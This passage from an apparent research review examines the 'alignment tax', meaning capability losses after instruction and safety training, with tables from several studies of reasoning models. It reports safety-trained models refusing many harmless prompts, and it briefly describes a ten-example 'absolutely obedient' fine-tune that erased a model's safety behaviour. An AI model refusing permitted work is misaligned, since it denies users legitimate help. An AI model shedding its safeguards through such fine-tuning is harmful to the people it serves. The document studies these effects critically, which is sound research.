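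A larger problem is that the correction leaves some apparent forgetting even when the "before" and "after" models are the same. Under the guessing assumption, a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions answers 73.3% of them without guessing. It guesses on the other 26.7% and gets 6.7% of the total right by luck. If it guesses afresh on a second run, three quarters of those lucky answers become wrong, so it loses 5% of the questions and gains another 5%. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points from each, which leaves 3.7% apparent forgetting.

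The formula goes wrong because it treats questions the model guessed on before training as average questions afterwards, when the model will probably have to guess on them again. For an unchanged model, the share of chance losses the formula removes equals the share of questions on which the model guesses, here 26.7%. It removes all of them only when the model guesses on every question, as in the example Harmon and colleagues use to motivate the correction, where two random classifiers each choose between two options.

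Guessing is often not uniform either. If the same model could always rule out two of the four options, it would reliably answer only 60% of the questions and guess on the other 40%. It would then lose 10% of the questions by chance on a second attempt, but the formula would still subtract only 1.3 points. If a model instead repeated the same guess every time, there would be no chance losses to remove, and the formula could overcorrect by only 1.3 points. In this example, the formula can leave in far more chance losses than it can wrongly subtract.

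Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling on forgetting, the share of questions that the model truly knew before training:

F_max = (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1)

A model can't forget what it never knew, so a weak model may show little forgetting only because it had little to lose.

Some results look different when the loss is compared with its ceiling. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.6% of the questions on free-response mathematics during instruction tuning, its lowest figure for any subject. But it had been able to answer only 3.7% of them, so it lost more than two fifths of what it could do. In liberal arts subjects it lost 7.6% of the questions out of a possible 64.6%, or about an eighth.

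### What released models lost and gained

The study covers 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, divided into about 100 subdomains, and the appendix adds more datasets for a total of 18. Each model answered every dataset at least three times, at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Base models received a few worked examples to show them the answer format, while aligned models received only instructions.

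The table shows selected results. All figures are percentages of the questions, corrected for guessing, and "known before" is the maximum possible forgetting.

| Training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
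| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from an aligned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
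| Reasoning, from an aligned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, from an aligned model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Instruction tuning is the closest of these stages to alignment training as a whole. All five general-purpose models in the table gained slightly more questions than they lost, so an average would show a small alignment bonus, but each model still lost between 6.7% and 10.8% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues call anything below 10% low and anything from 10% to 20% moderate. The code-specialized Qwen models did worse, with the 3-billion-parameter version losing 13.0% and gaining 7.4%.

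Reasoning training from a base model produced similar losses and larger gains, mostly in mathematics. QwQ-32B gained 54.8% of the free-response mathematics questions and lost 1.1%. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, had the worst result in the study. It lost 28.8% of all questions, more than half of those it could answer before this training. The paper lists it among models trained from an aligned starting point, but its printed ceilings are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Its losses were therefore probably measured from the base model, unlike those of the other models in that group.

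Instruction tuning caused smaller losses in larger Qwen models, and the difference is clearer when losses are measured as a share of the questions each model had answered correctly before tuning. By that measure, the smallest model lost about 17% and the largest about 9%. The paper is inconsistent about gains, which rise with model size according to its text but fall according to a figure caption. In the tables, they mostly fall. For the models with more pretraining on code, losses rose from 6.8% to 7.6% to 8.0% as size increased, then fell to 6.4% at 32 billion parameters.

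Harmon and colleagues identify culture and knowledge as the subjects most harmed by instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the culture questions and gained 3.9%. But the culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The knowledge category combines general knowledge questions with a counting task and a story comprehension test. History, law and geography are under liberal arts, where Llama lost 7.6% and gained 9.8%. The results therefore don't support a broad claim that instruction tuning erases cultural or factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also formed the categories partly by grouping tasks with similar patterns of forgetting, which makes differences between categories look sharper than they would if the groups had been chosen in advance.

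Losses in the knowledge category don't follow the trend with size either. They were 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% for the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest.

The gains in mathematics need some caution too. On MMLU, which supplies most of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, base models answered directly, while aligned models first reasoned step by step. After instruction tuning, the general-purpose Qwen models gained correct answers on 15.9% to 19.0% of these questions, but some of that gain must come from writing out the working. The losses call for similar caution, and Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may stop answering a question correctly without having lost the knowledge.

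### How many changes are random

Because the models choose their words at random, a question can change from right to wrong without any training in between. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p before training and q afterwards. The probability that its answer changes in either direction is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right come from random sampling, and only the last reflects a change in the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction and calls the noise from random sampling "prediction noise".

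The direct way to measure this noise is to compare a model with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He took two independent samples from the same model, and the average difference between them was zero, as expected. The item-level counts in such a test would not be zero, because random losses and gains cancel only in the average. Kaplan also cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-3.5 gave a different answer 2.8% of the time when asked again, and GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time.

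Harmon and colleagues include no null test in their tables, but they suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so its results are close to a null test. The model lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Without the correction for guessing, these figures would be roughly 2% each, assuming every question had four options. Any real change would only have added to them, so sampling noise for models like this one is probably no more than about 2% each way. The figures were higher on free-response mathematics, where the model lost 4.0% and gained 6.1%.

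Wang's results suggest more noise for other models. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that two models with similar accuracy a usually get different results on about a(1 − a) of the questions, which is 16% at an accuracy of 80%. The same rough conversion to raw figures implies that Qwen 2.5 32B changed its result on about 17.5% of the questions during instruction tuning. By this measure, the model before and after alignment differed about as much as two arbitrary models of equal accuracy. Wang also found that at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, sampling usually accounts for more of the disagreement than real differences between the models do. If that also holds at a temperature of 0.6, at least half of the questions that Qwen stopped answering correctly were lost at random, though the INTELLECT-2 results would suggest a share closer to a quarter.

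Noise could also explain part of the effect of model size. Wang's rule predicts disagreement on about 23% of questions at the smallest Qwen model's accuracy and 16% at the largest model's, so smaller models would seem to forget more even if training affected all sizes equally.

Harmon and colleagues checked their results against a stricter measure, which keeps only the questions on which two runs agree both before and after training. It correlated strongly with the corrected measure across subdomains, and the overall patterns stayed the same. This is good evidence that their ranking of models and subjects is sound, but it doesn't confirm the size of the losses, since one measure could be consistently higher than the other.

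Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. A model's average accuracy can differ between zero and normal temperatures. Using zero would also make item-level forgetting misleading, because a model whose probability of answering a two-option question correctly slips from 51% to 49% would appear to have forgotten the answer completely.

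Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, or reading the probability of the correct answer when the model doesn't need to reason first. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. Repeated answers also make it possible to estimate p(1 − p) for each checkpoint and subtract it from the observed changes. But with only five answers per question on a mathematics test, Wang's estimate of the real differences between models was off by about 70% before he corrected for the sample size.

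### An error bar for the net change

The lost and gained counts are also enough to put an error bar on the change in accuracy. Each question contributes −1 if the model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is F + BT − (BT − F)², using the raw shares, and the standard error of the net change is

SE = √( (F + BT − (BT − F)²)/N )

Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, a fine-tuned model misses 120 questions the original model got right and gets right 100 that the original missed. Its accuracy is 2 points lower, with a standard error of √(0.2196/1000), or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so the test doesn't establish an alignment tax. A sign test leads to the same conclusion. If losses and gains were equally likely, 220 changed answers would split at least as unevenly as 120 to 100 with a probability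 of about 0.20. At these rates, a 2-point loss would reach the usual threshold for significance with about 2,100 questions.

If accuracy fell from 70% to 68%, the standard error of the difference, calculated from those two scores alone, would be about 2.1 points. Pairing the results by question reduces it because both checkpoints tend to get the same questions wrong. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require results for each question, so others can't calculate the paired standard error when developers publish only overall scores.

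This error bar applies to the net change. A null test could show whether the 120 losses are real, but the error bar can't, because an unchanged model might also lose 100 correct answers and gain 100 others at random.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In some reading tests, many questions share one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT's score fell, has 9,622 questions in 588 related groups. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34.

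The ± figures in Harmon and colleagues' tables measure only the variation between runs on the same questions. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 14.0 ± 0.1% of the culture questions. The error is small because three runs of the same two tasks gave similar totals, but two other culture tasks could have given a very different result.

### Limits of comparing released models

Some of the comparisons come close to an experiment. Four of the models started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so differences in size or starting ability can't explain their results:

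| Model | Training data | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | small reasoning set | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenThinker 7B | mixed reasoning | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | mixed reasoning | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | code | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The model trained only on code lost the most, which supports Harmon and colleagues' view that narrow training data increases forgetting. But the two OpenThinker models were both trained on mixed data and still differ by 4.2 points, and OpenThinker3 lost only slightly more than the model trained on a small dataset. The developers also chose their own learning rates, training lengths and examples, any of which could have contributed to these differences.

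The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in reasoning models, but the two groups had different starting models and data. Thede and colleagues trained their own models, so they could hold these factors fixed. In a run with matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. The two results don't conflict, since DPO is not the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning, but a difference of that size could easily go undetected in a mixed collection of released models. Thede and colleagues also found no consistent effect of model size across seven models they trained with the same setup.

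For the alignment tax, the instruction-tuning results can't show whether SFT, preference training or safety data caused a loss, because they combine every stage between the base model and the release. Harmon and colleagues also left out the safety tests whenever a base model was involved, because the worked examples in the prompt would have influenced its behavior. The instruction-tuning results therefore include capability losses but don't measure the alignment gain that came with them.

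Released models are also a selected group. Developers test checkpoints before release and can discard those that lost too much capability, and they may have used replay or other remedies without reporting it. Low forgetting in released models therefore doesn't show that alignment training would do little damage without such selection and remedies.

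## Before-and-after experiments on safety training of reasoning models

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of safety training, so several research teams have safety-trained reasoning models themselves and tested them before and after. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering. In these experiments, the reference checkpoint is the model just before safety training. The teams measured the tax on reasoning tests and the gain on safety tests.

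### Two datasets for restoring safety

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues simplified the process of making a safe reasoning model into two stages, reasoning training and then safety training. For the first stage, they downloaded three 32-billion-parameter models (s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model) that other teams had already trained to reason, starting from the same Qwen chat model. Reasoning training had made all three better at hard problems but less safe, which in continual-learning terms means they had forgotten some of the chat model's safety training.

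Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, updating all the weights. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. For SafeChain, another DeepSeek model wrote long chains of thought in which it considered each request before declining it.

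The table gives the results for s1.1. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions and MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 dangerous prompts from the BeaverTails dataset to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
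| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal produced an alignment gain of 59.6 points and a tax of 30.9, while SafeChain produced a gain of 29.6 and a tax of 7.1. If the Qwen chat model were the reference instead, the same runs would show a tax of 8.3 points for DirectRefusal, and a reasoning gain of 15.6 points and a safety loss of 14.1 for SafeChain.

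For the other two models, the paper reports only GPQA:

| Model | DirectRefusal: gain | DirectRefusal: tax | SafeChain: gain | SafeChain: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 44.4 | 15.2 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| LIMO | 28.3 | 14.6 | −1.0 | 8.1 |

The DirectRefusal losses are large enough to be convincing. The SafeChain losses are less convincing, because the difference between two GPQA scores has a standard error of about 5 points if we ignore that both scores come from the same questions. The DeepSeek model's 1.0-point loss amounts to two questions. LIMO does not fit well with the idea that safety training trades reasoning ability for safety, since after SafeChain it scored worse on GPQA and was no safer.

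### Why DirectRefusal cost more

DirectRefusal probably made the models both safer and worse at reasoning by training them to stop reasoning early. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "what is the f word in spanish?". The original s1.1 reasons for more than 700 words and gives the answer. After SafeChain, it still reasons at length and tries to answer, but no longer finds the right word. After DirectRefusal, it reasons for one sentence and refuses. A model that doesn't reason about a harmful question is unlikely to answer it, but stopping early on a hard physics question would make a wrong answer more likely. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a later paper on safety training, describes DirectRefusal as bypassing reasoning entirely.

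The GPQA scores fit this explanation. The three reasoning models started between 49% and 59%, and after DirectRefusal they scored 35.4%, 40.4% and 34.9%, at or below the Qwen chat model's 40.4%. They had lost everything that reasoning training had added on this test. But the paper doesn't report how long the models' reasoning was on the benchmarks, which would be the obvious way to check the explanation. On MATH-500, s1.1 also ended 16 points below the chat model, so a return to its old way of answering doesn't explain all of its loss.

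Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss of reasoning also depends on how much the safety data differs from what the model would write itself. SafeChain's responses came from a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model lost the least reasoning ability when trained on them, but it also gained little safety. Data close to a model's existing behavior may simply change the model less, so this result doesn't show whether such data would preserve more reasoning for the same gain in safety.

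### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the distance explanation more directly. In their method, DGR, the model that is about to receive safety training first rewrites its training data. In separate steps, it is prompted to restate each chain of thought "in your own words" and each answer "naturally". One filter rejects rewrites longer than 5,000 tokens, and another rejects those with phrases showing that the model commented on the task instead of doing it. The original text replaces any rejected rewrite. Ordinary SFT follows, with the same settings as for the unmodified data.

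The main experiment used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, and three datasets of about 1,000 examples. Besides DirectRefusal, these were STAR-1, in which the chain of thought applies written safety policies, and R1-ACT, in which it follows a fixed three-step structure. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and responded safely to 38.3% of prompts on three safety tests. The table shows changes from that checkpoint:

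| Training data | Reasoning tax | Gain on three safety tests | Fall in harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, original | 39.3 | 61.2 | 53.9 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 9.1 | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| STAR-1, original | 17.1 | 60.1 | 38.0 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 13.7 | 59.8 | 50.3 |
| R1-ACT, original | 36.7 | 60.1 | 15.1 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 15.5 | 60.1 | 15.2 |

Xie and colleagues' headline result is a 30.2-point improvement over ordinary SFT on DirectRefusal, though the model still lost 9.1 points relative to the reference checkpoint. Rewriting the training examples thus removed about three quarters of the capability loss while reducing safety by only 3.2 points, or 0.7 on BeaverTails. This is the best evidence that most of DirectRefusal's capability loss was avoidable. Since the rewritten examples still taught the model to refuse, most of the loss must have come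 from how the original examples were written.

Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1 than with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, possibly because those two have the most rigid formats and so gave rewriting more to fix. The alignment gain also depended heavily on the test. Models trained on R1-ACT were safe on 98.4% of prompts in the three main tests but still gave harmful answers to about 40% of the BeaverTails prompts.

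Some of the reasoning losses may be failures to finish or format an answer. One of the four tests, MMLU-Pro, has questions with up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. Two of the safety-trained models scored 4.3% and 7.6%, which is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the score of the chat model it came from. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thinking and answer together, and a model that thinks at length could easily run out before answering.

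### How the amount of safety data affects the tax

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 unmodified DirectRefusal examples. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples rose. The models' responses to MATH-500 problems also became less like the original model's in both wording and meaning. Xie and colleagues conclude that the tax results from this shift in outputs.

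The experiment is weaker support for that than it looks. A model that stops solving problems will write different responses, so the two measures would fall together whatever the cause. The runs with more examples also had more training steps. A companion experiment avoids this second problem by fixing the number of examples at 600 and raising the share of rewritten ones from 0% to 100%, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. But the 0% condition should be the same as the 600-example run in the first experiment, which scored 16.4%. Unless the figures come from different tests, repeating this training can change the result by more than 12 points.

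Fine-tuning on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average on the three safety tests from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the other 990 added only about 10 points. If the loss in reasoning ability grows steadily with the amount of data, much of it comes from examples that add little safety. But Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so they haven't shown that such a model keeps its abilities.

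The ten-example models also refused many harmless prompts. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original model answered every harmless prompt, while the ten-example models answered between 30% and 52% of them. Training on the full DirectRefusal set did no better, at 49.8%, but training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, reached 81.2%. Refusing harmless questions makes a model less useful in a way that mathematics tests don't measure.

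### Reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the fall in a model's expected score on harmless reasoning problems, counted as zero if the score rises. The table below uses the paper's signed change in score instead, so that it also shows any improvement.

SAVeR² begins with brief SFT on responses to 100 harmful prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request's risks in its chain of thought. In the reinforcement learning that follows, GPT-4o scores the model's output on harmful prompts by whether the reasoning identifies the risk, the response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer offers useful alternatives. These rewards are another model's judgments against written criteria, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. The training also includes mathematics, programming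 and general problems whose answers can be checked, and it adjusts the safety gradient where it conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

They applied this to three DeepSeek reasoning models and compared it with other safety training. In each pair of figures below, the first is the change in the average of five mathematics, programming and knowledge tests, and the second is the change in the average of eight safety scores.

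| Model size | Model trained on STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning with one safety reward (GRPO) | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −2.5 / +47 | −1.7 / +48 | +1.5 / +52 |
| 7 billion | −4.0 / +39 | −3.8 / +35 | −0.7 / +49 |
| 14 billion | −4.7 / +26 | −0.9 / +21 | +0.5 / +33 |

The gains for the 14-billion-parameter model are calculated from a starting safety score of 60.8, the mean of the eight scores in the paper. The paper prints the starting score as 65.8.

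SAVeR² had the largest safety gain and the best reasoning result at every model size, but the reasoning changes are too small to show that it improves reasoning. Solving one more AIME problem adds 0.67 points to the five-test average, which is more than the improvement at 14 billion parameters. The average at 7 billion parameters does not show a fall from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although that is only ten problems out of 166.

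Because SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems, a near-zero change in scores doesn't show that its safety training caused no capability loss. The reasoning data may have raised the scores while the safety data lowered them. Isolating the effect of the safety data would require a comparison with the same run without it. Sun and colleagues use that baseline when they analyze a single training step, but their results compare the finished model only with the starting one. When they left out the reasoning data for the 7-billion-parameter model, its MATH-500 score fell from 92.8% to 90.6%, a much smaller loss than those from DirectRefusal.

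The main safety results also appear to come from a version of SAVeR² that refuses too much. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without these prompts, which wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding the harmless prompts to training cut the rate to 22.3% and lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

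The only evidence on capability for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 is its MMLU score, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3% after safety training. Its score for safe reasoning and answers rose from 47.1 to 78.4.

### How large the tax is, and why the studies disagree

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, provide a useful comparison across models. They trained five reasoning models on the SafeChain data, and separately with their own method, OPSA. In OPSA, the model learns from its own responses to the same prompts, with a copy of itself that has extra safety instructions as the teacher. Each pair gives the change in reasoning and then the change in a safety score that also penalizes refusing harmless prompts:

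| Model | SafeChain | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | −12.7 / +11.2 | −3.7 / +28.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | −5.1 / +4.8 | +0.6 / +22.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +0.2 / −4.0 | +2.5 / +13.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | −1.4 / +12.6 | −0.3 / +22.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 8 billion | −3.5 / +11.9 | −1.2 / +26.1 |

Larger reasoning models did not consistently lose less reasoning ability in these experiments. With SafeChain, larger Qwen models lost less than smaller ones, but the larger DeepSeek model lost more than the smaller one. The models trained on STAR-1 in the SAVeR² comparison also lost more as size increased.

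Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. That is hard to maintain for average scores, because OPSA raised the largest Qwen model's average. The gain came entirely from programming, however, and the model's mathematics and science scores fell slightly. SafeChain also raised the same model's score on one programming test by almost 10 points, which suggests that both kinds of training changed how it presented code. *EOPSA* (2026), which presents a later method in the same line, still treats the tax as a problem to solve. It reports that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the training loss, and that irrelevant differences in style dilute the safety signal.

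The tax also depends on which weights training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek models on DirectRefusal. Updating all the weights again reduced reasoning accuracy. They also tried LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and r limits how many independent directions it can have. With r set to 1, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability, so training on unmodified DirectRefusal data doesn't have to cause a large loss. This result may be specific to reasoning models, because LoRA did not avoid the trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The result also depends on the settings.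 When Xie and colleagues trained on unmodified DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a memory-saving variant, the three safety scores did not change.

Two of the experiments are nearly identical, but their results differ sharply on one benchmark. Huang et al. and Xie et al. both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. They measured similar losses on GPQA, 23.2 and 24.7 points, but on MATH-500 one team measured a loss of 42.8 points and the other 18.2. The models had scored almost the same before safety training, so the difference arose either in the training runs or in how the teams tested the trained models. It is larger than many of the differences between methods in these papers.

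Results for STAR-1 vary even more. The tax was 17.1 points on s1.1-7B but 4.0 on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the SAVeR² comparison. The two evaluations had only one test in common, MATH-500. The losses on it were 27.1 and 2.4 points, so the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the gap.

The alignment gains are even harder to compare. BeaverTails is the only safety test that Huang and colleagues share with Xie and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues didn't use it. The models also differed in how safe they were before safety training. LIMO gave harmful answers to 29.5% of the BeaverTails prompts at that point, so it could not have gained the 59.6 points that s1.1 did. Dividing the tax by the gain would make LIMO's trade-off look worse partly because LIMO was safer to begin with.

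## Tests of whether a lower score means a lost ability

A model's score can fall after alignment training for at least four reasons. Training may have overwritten what the model knew. The model may still have the ability but fail to use it when given the usual prompt, which researchers call spurious forgetting. It may give the right answer in a form that the grader doesn't recognize. Or it may refuse to answer, which the benchmark counts as an error. Backward transfer and forgetting measures record all four as the same loss. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions they count as lost may be format failures.

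### Format errors and refusals

Format errors and refusals are the easiest causes to check, because the model's saved answers are usually enough. One source of error is a change of scoring method between checkpoints. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, or by having the model write an answer and checking for an exact match. Lambert notes that the first method is more common for pretrained models, which lack a question-and-answer format, and that exact match is standard after alignment. An evaluator who follows both conventions will score the two models differently. Only exact match penalizes a model for failing to state its choice clearly, so the switch alone can lower the score.

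*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses 12 prompt templates for multiple-choice tests, which differ in wording and in details such as whether the options have letters or numbers. A second language model then judges whether each response means the same as the correct answer. If a loss after alignment shrinks under this more lenient scoring, part of it came from format.

The judge model's grading needs checking too. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two authors graded 235 responses by the same rules as the judge. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of the responses and also agreed strongly with the judge. However, an answer counts as correct under these rules if any part of it matches the correct one. A model that becomes wordier could therefore gain points by mentioning several possibilities, and agreement between graders wouldn't reveal this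 because they all follow the same rules.

Refusals can lower scores on tests unrelated to dangerous requests. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of legal questions about safety, reports frequent refusals and lower accuracy in its category on legal rights and obligations. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised every model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved most, possibly because it refused less often. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model also improved but refused about as often as before, so fewer refusals can't fully explain the gains.

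The order of training can also affect scores. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and to decline questions it can't answer. When safety training came first, general capability and factual accuracy fell substantially. When it came second, the model learned both kinds of refusal and kept its scores. The paper suggests that putting safety training first suppressed responses in general, in which case the lower scores would reflect less willingness to answer rather than lost knowledge.

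Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before alignment. Afterwards it gets 60 right and 27 wrong, refuses 8, and gives 5 answers that the grader can't read. Its accuracy on the 87 answers that the grader could read is 69%, so the 10-point loss almost disappears. That may be too high, since the model may have refused the harder questions. The number it could have answered correctly is between 60 and 73, depending on how many of the 13 refusals and unreadable answers are counted as correct. Grading the 5 unreadable answers by hand narrows this range, and comparing the two checkpoints only on questions that both answered removes the difference in difficulty.

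*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. The refusal count shouldn't also be used as a safety score. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models generally complied with requests more often than they produced harmful content, so some of their safe answers weren't refusals.

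### Recovering an ability by changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation for spurious forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023, published 2024). On their account, a model first infers which task a prompt poses and then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases this inference toward tasks like those in its training data. The model keeps the old ability but no longer selects it, and a different prompt can bring it back.

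Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, write a similar idea as a sum over the model's abilities c:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c)

Suppose a model recognizes a translation request 95% of the time and then translates correctly 80% of the time, for a score of 76%. After alignment training, its score is 24%. It may now recognize the request only 30% of the time but still translate correctly 80% of the time when it does (0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24). Or it may recognize the request as often as before but translate correctly only about 25% of the time. A better prompt would restore the score in the first case but not in the second.

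Sun and colleagues trained five models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 classification tasks in sequence. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one trained model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a different task, so it was evidently performing the wrong task. For each task they examined, the researchers then took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it, and searched for a string of meaningless tokens to add to each prompt. With these strings, the models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and Mistral-7B answered all of them on one task.

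That figure probably overstates what the models had retained. The search found a separate string for each question, using the correct answer or the first fifth of a good explanation as its target. GPT-4o judged that the first fifth of an explanation rarely gave the answer away. But there were only three labels to choose from, so a string of tokens could push a model toward the right one whether or not it knew the answer. Running the same search on questions the model had never answered correctly would test this, but the experiment had no such control.

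In a simpler test, the models received the opening of a correct explanation and finished it themselves. Given the first 20%, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models partly recovered. Full recovery required 30% to 40% for the largest model and 80% for the smallest. The first 40% already revealed the answer in about a quarter of the explanations, so the evidence is much better for partial recovery than for full recovery.

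### Retraining on part of the old data

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided leaking answers by using facts that are independent of each other. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a randomly initialized model on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on questions about people in that group, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the final stage, the model's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

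To find out what the model still knew, the researchers retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so this retraining could restore the model's way of answering but couldn't teach it the facts in the test. Accuracy on the test half recovered to 96%, even when the retraining came at the end of training on the new people.

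The graph of these results uses different measures before and after retraining, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. On the stricter measure, which requires the complete answer, accuracy without retraining was 11%. Retraining could therefore restore about 85 of the roughly 89 points lost, and the remaining 4 or so may be real loss. This is strong evidence that most of the facts survived. It doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough, since half of the old questions covered tens of thousands of people.

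Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an "absolutely obedient" identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, which brought the score back to about 99%.

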